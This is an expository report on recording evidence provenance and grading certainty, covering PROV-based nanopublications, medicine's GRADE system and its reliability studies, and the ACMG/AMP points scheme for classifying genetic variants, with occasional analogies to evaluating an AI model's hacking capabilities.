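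If authors record the provenance of their evidence, software can find shared sources. GA4GH's format has a field for the larger dataset that a result came from, and the SEPIO Framework's *Evidence Line* has a more general "derived from" field. A program can use these fields to trace each paper to its data and group papers that used the same registry. Records can far outnumber sources. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset of reasoning problems built from Gene Ontology claims, contains 225,507 records from 2,099 families of sources, or about 107 records per family. According to its documentation, provenance can be used to group records but doesn't show that they are statistically independent. Two registries with different names, for example, might contain many of the same patients.

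Evidence can also be independent with respect to one kind of error but not another. If a developer and an outside evaluator each run Model A on the same 60 tasks, the second test guards against mistakes in the developer's scoring, but not against the possibility that the tasks don't resemble real attacks. A grader who counted the two tests as separate lines of evidence would overstate the support for a claim about real attacks, but not necessarily for the narrower claim that the model solves few of these 60 tasks.

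### Withdrawing a dataset

Following links backwards from a claim shows what it rests on. Following them forwards from a dataset shows which claims depend on it. Imagine that the owners of the patient registry discover the wrong diagnoses and withdraw it. A program starts at the registry, finds every analysis that used it, then every evidence line that used those analyses, then every claim that rests on those lines, and finally any claims that rest on other claims. The results might be:

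| Claim | Evidence | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Variant V causes the disease | Three papers, all using the registry | No support left |
| People with variant V need yearly screening | The claim above | Needs review |
| Variant W causes the disease | One paper using the registry, and one experiment on cells | One evidence line left |
| Variant X is harmless | A separate population database | Unaffected |

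The search finds the first three claims, and somebody then has to reassess each of them. The first claim, that variant V causes the disease, may still be true, but the three papers no longer support it.

Software engineers call this a "blast-radius" query. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that searches records of AI agents' work this way to find every run affected by a faulty input or model version. Its target response time is half a second or less. The system can also reconstruct the graph as it stood on an earlier date, which would help a regulator judge whether a developer's decision was reasonable given what the developer knew then.

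Such a query would be useful if, for example, the answers to a popular set of hacking tasks were found in the models' training data. Without recorded links, each developer would have to search its own reports for claims that relied on those tasks, and outsiders would have to trust that the search was thorough.

The query finds only recorded dependencies. If a review article repeats a figure from the registry and a later paper cites only the review, the query won't link the later claim to the registry, and the claim will look unaffected. This is a realistic risk because biological databases often copy claims from one another.

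### Sources that disagree

The provenance part of a standard nanopublication can record where an assertion came from, but it isn't designed for a claim that ten papers support and two dispute. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, by Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, adds an optional part for such cases. The new part uses PROV-K, an extension of PROV that can list supporting and conflicting sources and record how probable the claim's creator thinks the claim is.

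They tried this on CoreKB, a database of claims about genes and cancer that software extracts from scientific papers. They published 197,511 claims in the new format. The software had rated 156,172 reliable and 41,339 unreliable because the evidence conflicted. They left out 33,588 claims that had too little evidence.

One of the reliable claims is that the gene ANP32A acts as a tumour suppressor in pancreatic cancer. The record gives it a probability of 0.75 and lists three supporting sentences and one conflicting sentence. But the sentence listed as conflicting states that the gene's activity inhibits the growth of pancreatic cancer cells, which is what a tumour suppressor does. It also mentions resistance to a cancer drug, which may be why the software misclassified it. The wording of the four sentences suggests that they all come from the title and abstract of one paper. If so, together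 they are a single line of evidence for the claim.

PROV-K can also record that an agent trusts a particular claim, or that it trusts everything another agent asserts in a given field. The second option is too coarse for safety work, because an evaluator might reasonably trust a developer's token counts but not its account of why a model failed.

To demonstrate trust in individual claims, Menotti and colleagues had three language models, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o mini, estimate the probability of 45,649 of the reliable claims. All three models are far behind current ones. For the ANP32A claim, Llama's estimate was 0.8 and the other two models' estimates were 0.1. A manual check found the claim highly reliable. In a random sample of 200 claims, human checkers accepted 76% of Llama's estimates, 75% of DeepSeek's and 58% of GPT-4o mini's.

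The trust records built from these estimates are easy to misread. The researchers combined the three models into a "crowd" by multiplying each estimate by that model's accuracy and taking the average. Even if all three models were certain of a claim, the crowd's score would be only:

(0.75 × 1 + 0.58 × 1 + 0.76 × 1) / 3 ≈ 0.70

A reader could mistake this for a 30% chance that the claim is false. Dividing by the sum of the accuracies instead of by 3 would give 1, as a weighted average should.

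The researchers also recorded an agent as trusting a claim only if its estimate for that claim was high compared with its other estimates, with the top quarter as the cut-off. GPT-4o mini gave exactly 0.85 to 51% of the claims, but the network records it as trusting only 6% of claims. 33,756 claims have no trust link from any of the three models or the crowd. Many of these may have had high estimates, so a missing link doesn't mean the models thought the claim was probably false.

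### A complete trail to a bad experiment

Suppose the developer of Model A links its test record to the exact model version, the 60 tasks, the settings, the full logs and the names of the staff. Every hash matches, and an outside reviewer received the identifiers on the day of the test. But a mistake in the settings blocked the model's network connection to 50 of the 60 target systems, so it could not have solved those tasks however skilled it was. Although the record is complete and accurate, the result is almost worthless as evidence that the model lacks hacking skills.

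PROV was never meant to prevent this, because W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information that people can use to assess quality, which leaves the assessment to them. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) also notes that PROV does not establish that source records are true. By contrast, *EVI* (Al Manir, Clark and colleagues, 2023) extends PROV to treat a result's provenance as evidence that it is correct. That makes sense when the result comes from a well-run experiment. For Model A, the provenance is a reason to reject the result, but readers will see this only if they open the logs and recognise what the failed connections mean.

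A simple control would have exposed the fault, because a skilled person trying the same tasks with the same settings would also have failed. SEPIO Framework has a separate field for the quality of information, and its guidance mentions checking whether controls showed that the instruments were working. Someone still has to fill in the field, using ratings that SEPIO leaves each community to define.

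## How medicine grades certainty, and how well the grades perform

Much of medicine now rates evidence with one scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. An international working group developed it in the 2000s, after an appraisal of 106 earlier rating systems found that none could distinguish strong evidence from weak (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*). More than 110 organisations have endorsed GRADE. Cochrane, the largest single producer of systematic reviews (which gather all the research on a question), has required GRADE tables in its reviews since 2013.

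Guidance on GRADE spread across many papers over 20 years and became disorganised and partly out of date, as Guyatt (2025) admits in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. He and other GRADE developers therefore published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* articles in 2025.

### From studies to a grade

Graders assess one outcome at a time, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks, and consider all the studies of that outcome together. Usually a meta-analysis has already pooled the results into one estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies.

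The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Other studies of treatments start at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain that patients who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove, a problem called confounding. Graders then look for five problems and can take off one level for each, or two if the problem is severe:

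| Problem | What the grader asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in how researchers ran the studies have distorted the results? | Doctors knew which patients were getting the drug |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a good explanation? | In one trial the drug halved the risk, and in another it did nothing |
| Imprecision | Is the confidence interval too wide to support the claim? | The drug might prevent 60 deaths per 1,000 patients or cause 36 |
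| Indirectness | Did the studies examine something other than what the claim is about? | The trials measured pain, but the claim is about movement |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable studies missing? | All the published trials are small, and the manufacturer paid for them |

Model A's practice tasks raise a problem of indirectness, because they stand in for real attacks.

Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge, because graders have to guess at studies they can't see. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in print and 11 appeared as positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and 3 others.

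Evidence from non-randomised studies can also move up, for three reasons:

- **A large effect.** If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, graders can add one level, and for a fivefold change they can add two. Confounding is unlikely to explain differences that big. Babies who sleep on their fronts, for instance, have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, so this evidence can rise from low to moderate.
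- **A dose-response gradient.** Larger doses go with larger effects. This can mislead: studies once linked more coffee to more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.
- **Opposing confounding.** An effect appears even though every plausible bias would have made it look smaller. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* includes this reason, but Core GRADE leaves it out.

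### A grade that falls from high to low

A stent is a small tube that holds open an artery of the heart. Patients who receive one usually take two drugs to prevent blood clots, and doctors have to decide for how long. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) work through this question in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, using nine trials with 28,088 patients. A longer course prevented 8 more heart attacks per 1,000 patients per year than a shorter one (confidence interval 2 to 12). Hultcrantz and colleagues grade the claim that the benefit is small, which they define as 4 to 11 fewer heart attacks per 1,000.

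| Step | Finding | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | No serious flaws | High |
| Inconsistency | Results ranged from about half the risk to slightly more risk | Moderate |
| Indirectness | No serious gap | Moderate |
| Publication bias | No sign of it | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The interval of 2 to 12 extends beyond 4 to 11 at both ends | Low |

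The evidence on deaths from the same nine trials received a different grade. The longer course led to 2 more deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 0 to 4. Hultcrantz and colleagues had high certainty that this effect was small, because the trials agreed and the interval was narrow. A single grade for all the evidence on longer treatment would have hidden this difference.

Neither grade settles what doctors should do. GRADE keeps certainty separate from the strength of a recommendation, which depends on more than the quality of the evidence, as Balshem, Helfand and colleagues (2011) put it. The longer course also caused 6 more cases of serious bleeding per 1,000 and made no difference to strokes. Hultcrantz and colleagues suppose that patients mind a serious bleed as much as a heart attack, and a death five times as much. The balance per 1,000 patients is then:

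8 heart attacks prevented − 6 bleeds − (5 × 2 deaths) = −8

Given these values, doctors should recommend the shorter course. People with different values could accept all the grades and still reach another conclusion. Low certainty generally leads to a weak recommendation, though guideline panels sometimes make a strong one.

### What "high certainty" means

The GRADE Working Group has changed how it defines its grades. In the older wording, preserved in its *GRADE system for assessing strength of evidence base*, high certainty meant that further research was "very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate of effect", and low certainty meant that further research was likely to change the estimate. These definitions are awkward because they are forecasts about research, and an estimate can also stay the same because nobody runs another study. In a later wording, which the Finnish guideline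 publisher Käypä hoito used in *Grading the quality of evidence* (2011), high certainty meant that a reader could be very confident that the true effect was close to the estimate.

Hultcrantz and colleagues argued that this was still wrong, because decisions rarely depend on whether an estimate is exact. Suppose a patient will accept a drug's bleeding risk only if it lowers her risk of stroke by at least 2 percentage points. She doesn't need to know whether the true reduction is 2.1 points or 3. They therefore defined certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range, which is now the official definition.

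It follows that the same evidence can deserve different grades. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If there are no other problems, the grades are:

| Claim | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids prevent some deaths | No | High |
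| They prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000 | No | High |
| They prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 | Yes | Moderate |

A machine-readable grade needs its threshold stored with it, because the grade depends on the threshold. A database that stored only "corticosteroids for pneumonia: high" would leave the threshold out. Two organisations that agreed about the evidence could still record different grades if they used different thresholds.

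Under Core GRADE, graders choose one of two thresholds, either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. Earlier guidance also had thresholds for moderate and large effects, but graders found them hard to use. Core GRADE also sets the wording for each level of certainty. At high certainty a treatment "improves" an outcome, at moderate it "likely improves" it, and at low it "may improve" it. At very low certainty, reviewers should write that they are very uncertain.

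Graders can use this wording to decide how many levels to take off. In patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of corticosteroids resulted in 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose. But the interval included both an important benefit (60 fewer deaths) and an important harm (36 more). Guyatt and colleagues take off two levels for imprecision, partly because "may reduce deaths" seems a fairer summary than "likely reduces deaths". This is practical but a little circular, since readers will assume that the grade determined the wording.

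Reviewers don't always keep up with these changes. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients*, a recent review of remote treatment for lung disease, still explains its grades in terms of further research. It also assigns them by counting, rating evidence as moderate if it passes four of the five tests and low if it passes three. The vasculitis evidence fails only on imprecision, so it would be moderate by that method. Under GRADE it is low, because the imprecision is severe enough to lower the grade by two levels.

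### Do graders agree?

In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues tested GRADE on three systematic reviews from their own research centre. Two experienced reviewers independently graded the evidence in each review. The table shows kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Where at least one grader gave the same answer every time, the team couldn't calculate kappa and reported the percentage of matching judgements instead.

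| Judgement | Lung infection in infants (51 assessments) | Torn shoulder tendons (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% matched | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% matched | 100% matched | 100% matched |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% matched | 0.18 |

Graders agreed best on inconsistency, where they could often rely on a standard statistic for how much study results vary. Agreement was most consistently poor on imprecision. Many outcomes had no accepted threshold for an important effect, and some had no meta-analysis, so there was no single confidence interval to judge. For risk of bias, graders struggled to combine scores for individual studies into one overall judgement, especially when the studies weren't randomised. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest grade, "very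 low", because some reserved it for outcomes with no evidence at all.

The perfect agreement on indirectness is weak evidence of how well people can judge it. Both graders marked every item in those two reviews as direct, and the study left out the question that often requires the most judgement, which is whether the patients in the trials resembled the patients of interest.

Mustafa and colleagues (2013) got much better results. After two training exercises, 25 people graded the evidence for 16 outcomes. Fifteen were members of the GRADE Working Group, and the rest were students of research methods. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was about 0.3 when they gave a quick overall impression and about 0.7 when they went through GRADE's steps. Discussing the evidence in pairs didn't improve it further.

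*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) reports an agreement of 0.56, which falls between the other two results. Thirteen professional reviewers graded 160 sets of evidence, with two reviewers grading each set. They had a practice exercise and standardised summaries of the evidence, but almost half had used GRADE on no more than five reviews. The training and summaries probably account for some of the gap between these studies. Hartling's graders were experienced in systematic reviews but had to decide for themselves what counted as an important effect.

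Some of the disagreement arises before graders turn to the GRADE guidance, when they judge the risk of bias in each study. Users of RoB 2, Cochrane's main tool for randomised trials, answer questions on five topics, such as missing data, and an algorithm turns the answers into a rating. But Guyatt and colleagues cite studies that found low agreement between its users. They also report that teams often misuse ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies, and that its questions are slow to answer and easy to misunderstand. They favour a simpler tool for trials, ROBUST-RCT, which is so new that few people have experience with it.

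Reviewers also have no agreed rule for turning separate flaws into an overall rating. In three published reviews that Guyatt and colleagues describe, one team rated a study at high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw, another required two, and the third required three. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a flaw distorts a result.

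### Do higher grades hold up better?

Gartlehner and colleagues also ran the first major test of whether GRADE predicts which findings will last. They took 50 sets of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight trials, and reconstructed what was known at earlier dates, such as after the first four trials. Thirteen reviewers then graded these partial sets without seeing the final results. An estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance hadn't changed.

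In a survey, producers and users of systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to be stable, and at most 33% of those with the lowest grade. On the strictest of three definitions of stability, the actual figures were 71% and 54%. The researchers used the C index to measure how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a higher grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect scheme 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

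Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low grades were too strict, but their choice of evidence suggests another explanation. Every set of evidence they studied eventually earned a high grade, so the study left out treatments that looked promising early but later failed, and questions that stayed unresolved. Weak early evidence was therefore bound to look better in this sample than it does in general.

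Later studies avoided this problem by comparing original Cochrane reviews with their updates. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, Howick and colleagues (2020) found no overall change in grades across 48 reviews and didn't look at changes in the size of effects. They asked whether evidence gets better over time. Their result doesn't show that individual grades were reliable, because as many grades could have risen as fallen.

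Djulbegovic and colleagues compared the grades in 207 pairs of reviews. Low and very low grades had about twice the odds (interval 1.2 to 4.1) of later crossing the line between low and moderate than high and moderate grades did, and no high or moderate grade fell to very low. This fits the theory, but part of the difference may be automatic. New trials add patients and narrow the confidence interval, which tends to raise grades, and evidence already graded high can't rise.

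They also found that effect sizes changed by the same average ratio, 1.02, whether the evidence had moved up or down across that line. They considered this a challenge to a core principle of evidence-based medicine, but the challenge is weaker than it sounds. Only 16 reviews had moved down, and the interval for their ratio ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so a GRADE assessor would mark the finding down for imprecision. An average ratio can also be close to 1 when individual estimates are far off in opposite directions. Under GRADE, a low grade means that evidence is less dependable, not that it exaggerates benefits.

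*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) addressed this by measuring how far estimates moved in either direction. It covered 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials, updated in the same period as those in the 2022 study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

| Original grade | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
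| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-graded estimates typically changed by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the three lower grades, which followed no clear order. The number of problems graders found predicted stability slightly better than the grades did. Results were stable in 93% of cases with no problems, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

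The disagreement between these studies is therefore smaller than their conclusions suggest. Gartlehner and colleagues compared early evidence with a large final body of trials, which is a harder test than comparing it with one update. An update may add very little, and in 71 of the cases in the 2022 study it added a single trial. Both Gartlehner's study and the 2024 one also had few high grades, 17 and 29 respectively, so chance could explain part of the difference between 71% and 93%. On balance, a high grade does seem to predict stability, but there is little reason to think a moderate grade predicts it better than a very low one does.

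High-graded claims could pass all of these tests and still be false, because if every new trial repeats the flaw of the old ones, the estimate will be stable but wrong. The tests also mostly follow the older idea that good evidence doesn't change. Under the 2017 definition, an estimate could shrink by half without discrediting a high grade, as long as the true effect was still above the threshold.

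### Criticisms of GRADE

Many critics object that the grades are subjective. GRADE's defenders don't really deny this, but reply that graders must give reasons for each step, so readers can see which judgement to dispute. Mustafa's results partly support them, because unstructured judgement was much less consistent. But written reasons help only those who read them, and most guideline users will see just the grade. Software could make some steps more uniform, but Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, warn that automation shouldn't replace the interpretive part of the work.

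Djulbegovic and colleagues criticise GRADE for adding up steps for very different problems, even though two flaws might push a result in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Core GRADE makes some allowance for this. For example, in trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors who knew which patients had taken it would probably have blamed it for more side effects. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so Guyatt and colleagues agree with the reviewers that the lack of blinding was no reason to lower the grade.

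Another complaint is that too little evidence gets a good grade. Half of the 150 reviews in the 2024 study started at low or very low, although all of them were based on randomised trials. If most claims share the bottom two grades, and those grades don't predict which claims will last, they are little help in choosing between them. The defence is that weak evidence has seriously misled doctors before. Observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause cut the risk of heart attack by 40–50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it before a large randomised trial suggested that it raised the risk. A low grade would have given doctors fair warning without showing that the claim was false.

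The rule that starts randomised trials two levels above other studies may be the most disputed. Hartling and colleagues objected that it treats all other studies alike. A careful study that follows two groups of patients forward in time and adjusts for their differences starts at the same level as one that measures a single group before and after treatment. Kolaski and colleagues point out that the rule also relies on labels that even trained methodologists apply inconsistently.

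GRADE's developers reply that weaker designs can lose another level and strong results can gain one or two. Core GRADE also makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. In a study of more than 97,000 people, colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) perforated the bowel in 0.85 of every 1,000. Perforation almost never happens spontaneously, so Guyatt and colleagues consider this evidence as good as that from a rigorous trial, even without a comparison group. The exception suggests that the certainty of evidence depends on whether something else could explain the result, and randomisation is one way of ruling that out.

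None of the predictive studies tested the head start that GRADE gives randomised trials. Gartlehner's evidence and the 150 reviews came entirely from randomised trials, and the 2022 study included few observational studies. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that GRADE might be better at separating trials from observational studies than at ranking trials. It would be useful to know whether this is true before adapting GRADE to AI safety, where an evaluation like the test of Model A has no control group and would not start at high certainty.

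## Grades that add up: the scoring of genetic variants

A GRADE level has no number attached, so a reader can't tell how much more likely a claim is to be true at "high" than at "moderate". Geneticists have a scheme that comes much closer to giving a number. Laboratories use it to decide whether a variant in a person's DNA causes a disease, and doctors act on the result. In *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) expected doctors to change a patient's treatment or monitoring when a laboratory reports a harmful variant, and to stop monitoring relatives who don't carry it.

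Their rules are called the ACMG/AMP rules, after the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. They cover diseases that a change in a single gene can cause, and they sort variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty. Richards and colleagues admit the figure is arbitrary, but geneticists had been using the word in many different ways and needed a common definition.

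### From criteria to a class

The rules contain 28 criteria, each with a code and a usual strength. These are some of them:

| Code | Finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| PVS1 | The variant should stop the gene from making its protein, and loss of that protein is known to cause the disease | Very strong, pathogenic |
| PS2 | The variant is new in the patient, and tests confirmed who both parents are | Strong, pathogenic |
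| PM2 | The variant is absent from databases of the general population | Moderate, pathogenic |
| PP3 | Prediction software suggests that the variant is harmful | Supporting, pathogenic |
| BS1 | The variant is too common to cause a disease this rare | Strong, benign |
| BP4 | Prediction software suggests that the variant is harmless | Supporting, benign |
| BA1 | The variant has a frequency above 5% in a population database | Enough alone for "benign" |

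A laboratory identifies the criteria a variant meets and looks up the combination in a list. For instance, one strong and one moderate criterion make a variant likely pathogenic, and one strong and three moderate make it pathogenic. If the evidence conflicts or matches no combination, the variant is of uncertain significance. Laboratories can use their judgement to raise or lower the strength of a criterion.

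Richards and colleagues considered assigning points to each criterion instead. Most respondents at a 2013 workshop preferred this, but the working group decided that points would imply more precision than the science supported.

### The arithmetic behind the rules

Three years after the rules came out, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues showed in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* that the rules were already close to a points system. The committee's list of combinations nearly follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, although the committee had not considered that formula.

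The list often allows two criteria of one strength to replace one of the next strength up. Two supporting criteria can replace a moderate one, and two moderate criteria can replace a strong one. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so if a supporting criterion multiplies them by r, a moderate one multiplies them by r², a strong one by r⁴ and a very strong one by r⁸.

To find r, Tavtigian and colleagues needed a prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. They used 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Five of the six combinations for "likely pathogenic" multiply the odds by at least r⁶, and they should raise the probability to about 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. Going from 1/9 to 9 means multiplying by 81, so r⁶ = 81, which makes r about 2.08 and r⁸ about 350.

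The follow-up paper, *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), turned the exponents into points that a laboratory can add:

| Strength | Points | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.3 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

Benign criteria have negative points. The total converts into a probability in two steps:

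multiplier = 350^(points / 8)

probability = (multiplier × prior) / ((multiplier − 1) × prior + 1)

*Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of infertile men, applied the points with these cut-offs. The probabilities follow from the formula with a prior of 0.10:

| Points | Class | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | At least 0.994 |
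| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 0.90 to 0.988 |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 0.10 to 0.81 |
| −1 to −6 | Likely benign | 0.05 to 0.001 |
| −7 or less | Benign | Below 0.001 |

Suppose a laboratory scores an invented variant like this:

| Evidence | Code | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from population databases | PM2 | 2 |
| A different change at the same position in the protein causes the disease | PM5 | 2 |
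| One prediction program suggests harm | PP3 | 1 |
| A second prediction program suggests harm | PP3 | 1 |

The total is 6 points. The multiplier is 350^(6/8), or about 81, and the probability is 8.1 / 9 = 0.90, so the variant barely qualifies as likely pathogenic. But the laboratory has counted PP3 twice. Richards and colleagues allow it only once per variant, because prediction programs often rely on the same inputs, such as whether other species have the same protein sequence. With 5 points, the multiplier is about 39 and the probability about 0.81. The variant is now of uncertain significance, although the evidence that it is pathogenic is only a little weaker than the laboratory thought.

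Points also make conflicting evidence easier to handle. Under a strict reading of the 2015 rules, a single supporting benign criterion could turn a clearly pathogenic variant into an uncertain one. Tavtigian and colleagues calculate that a variant with one very strong and two moderate pathogenic criteria still has a 0.997 probability of being pathogenic after losing one point for such a criterion. A variant with two strong pathogenic criteria and one strong benign criterion has 4 points and a probability of 0.675, so it is still classed as uncertain.

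The same arithmetic exposed two mistakes among the 18 combinations that nobody had noticed while the rules were a list. The rules class two strong criteria as pathogenic, but these are worth only 8 points, which gives a probability of 0.975. One very strong and one moderate criterion are worth 10 points, or a probability of 0.994, yet the rules class them as only likely pathogenic.

The analysis by Tavtigian and colleagues supports the claim that the rules mostly agree with one another, which is narrower than their conclusion that the rules are "fundamentally sound". They derived the 350 from the experts' combinations and definition of "likely", not from counts of how many variants turned out to be harmful. Experts who consistently overrated every kind of evidence could have written rules that agree just as well. Tavtigian and colleagues propose testing the weights against experimental data,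 which the points make possible because each one stands for definite odds.

### Double counting and the wrong prior

The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which can fail when software tools share inputs or studies share patients. Richards and colleagues warn that the same patients and relatives often appear in several papers, and suggest looking for overlapping authors or institutions as a first clue. Criterion PP5 also risks counting evidence twice. It gives a point if a reputable source calls the variant pathogenic but hasn't made its evidence available, so the laboratory can't check whether that source relied on evidence the laboratory has already counted.

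A simple safeguard is to cap the combined points for related evidence. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of an inherited heart-rhythm disorder, includes analyses that cap the combined score for prediction software and the variant's location in the protein at the equivalent of one strong criterion. Harmful variants cluster in certain parts of a protein, so the two criteria partly reflect the same fact.

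ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft machine-readable format for the next version of the rules, has caps at every level. In its example, about a variant that causes deafness, observations of affected people are worth 2.5 and 3 points, but a cap reduces the total from 5.5 to 5. Caps are crude because they also discard points from independent evidence. The example also shows how easily a score can confuse readers. Its three main categories have 9, 4 and 7 points, which add up to 20, but the stated total is 16, probably because the 9 already includes the 4.

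The prior can be wrong too. A prior of 0.10 is reasonable for a sick patient whose test finds about ten variants in relevant genes, one of which is probably the cause. It also roughly matches measurements for some kinds of variant in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. But the rules don't allow a lower prior. A variant that meets no criteria must be classified as uncertain, and with a prior below 0.10 it would count as likely benign without any evidence. With odds of 350 for very strong evidence, the prior also can't exceed 0.32, because two supporting benign criteria would then no longer be enough for "likely benign".

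Now suppose that a laboratory finds the 6-point variant while screening a healthy person, and that only 1 in 100 such variants is harmful. The probability is:

(81 × 0.01) / (80 × 0.01 + 1) = 0.45

The evidence is the same, but the variant is now slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. It would need 10 points, normally enough for "pathogenic", to have more than a 90% chance of being harmful. Richards and colleagues call for extra caution with healthy people, but the points don't adjust for it. The 2020 paper lists two weaknesses of the system: the range of priors is narrow, and users can't see the Bayesian reasoning behind the points. Someone who only adds up the points may never realise that there is a prior.

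### Do laboratories agree?

*Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test on 99 variants from all five classes. All nine laboratories classified 9 of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. Every laboratory used both the new rules and its own earlier system.

The laboratories fully agreed on only 34% of variants. Sharing the new rules did not make them more consistent with one another. Alpha, a statistic like kappa that works for more than two graders, was 0.70 with the new rules and 0.77 with the laboratories' own systems, which was not a significant difference. The new rules did make laboratories more cautious, since where a laboratory's two answers differed, the one from the new rules was closer to "uncertain" in 48 of 72 cases.

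After emails and conference calls, the nine laboratories agreed on 71%. Amendola and colleagues concluded that sharing data and discussing the case could resolve most differences, but that some would remain because classification takes judgement. They recommended clarifying more than a dozen of the criteria. PVS1, for example, shouldn't apply to some variants near the end of a gene, where the cell may still make a shortened protein. The 71% measures agreement after discussion, though, and a patient's sample usually goes to one laboratory, which classifies it without that discussion.

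Laboratories also adapt the rules. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes, but only 36% of those asked about the criteria used them exactly as written. Some adaptation is necessary, because a variant that is too common to cause one disease may still be rare enough to cause another. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a research consortium, therefore set up expert panels to write versions of the rules for particular genes and diseases. A central working group checks that the panels' versions are consistent, according to *The future role of facial image analysis in ACMG classification guidelines*.

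ACMG (2025) announced at its annual meeting that version 4.0, a full revision of the rules, keeps the five classes but replaces the list of combinations with points, which the 2015 working group had turned down. The revision isn't in force yet. Its third phase of testing began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, and ClinGen describes the standard as a draft and its calculator as not for clinical use.

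Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, report an earlier phase with 30 variants and an average of 26 classifications for each. Everyone had the same evidence, so any disagreement had to come from how people applied the rules. When the classes were merged into three (harmful, uncertain and harmless), more than 90% of the classifications matched for 28 of the 30 variants. On the usual five classes, the answers were unanimous for 12 of the 30, or 40%. That is a bigger improvement on the 34% in 2016 than it looks, because unanimity is far harder to reach among 26 people than among three. But the laboratories in 2016 didn't all have the same evidence, so we can't credit the new rules with all of the improvement.

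The pilot also asked the experts whether they believed the result. For two of the variants with −1 point, almost all of them arrived at "likely benign", but 42% disagreed with that result. Under the 2018 formula, a variant with −1 point has about a 5% chance of being harmful, which meets the definition of "likely benign". Either the experts demand more certainty than the definition does, or they don't trust the points. Either way, the high agreement shows that they followed the instructions, not that they found the answer convincing.

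### Stars, conflicts and changes of class

Laboratories can submit their classifications to ClinVar, the public database. ClinVar gives each variant from zero to four stars for how much review the classification has had:

| Stars | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No submitter has explained its criteria |
| 1 | One submitter has explained its criteria, or several have and they disagree |
| 2 | Several submitters have explained their criteria, and they agree |
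| 3 | An expert panel has reviewed the variant |
| 4 | The classification comes from a practice guideline |

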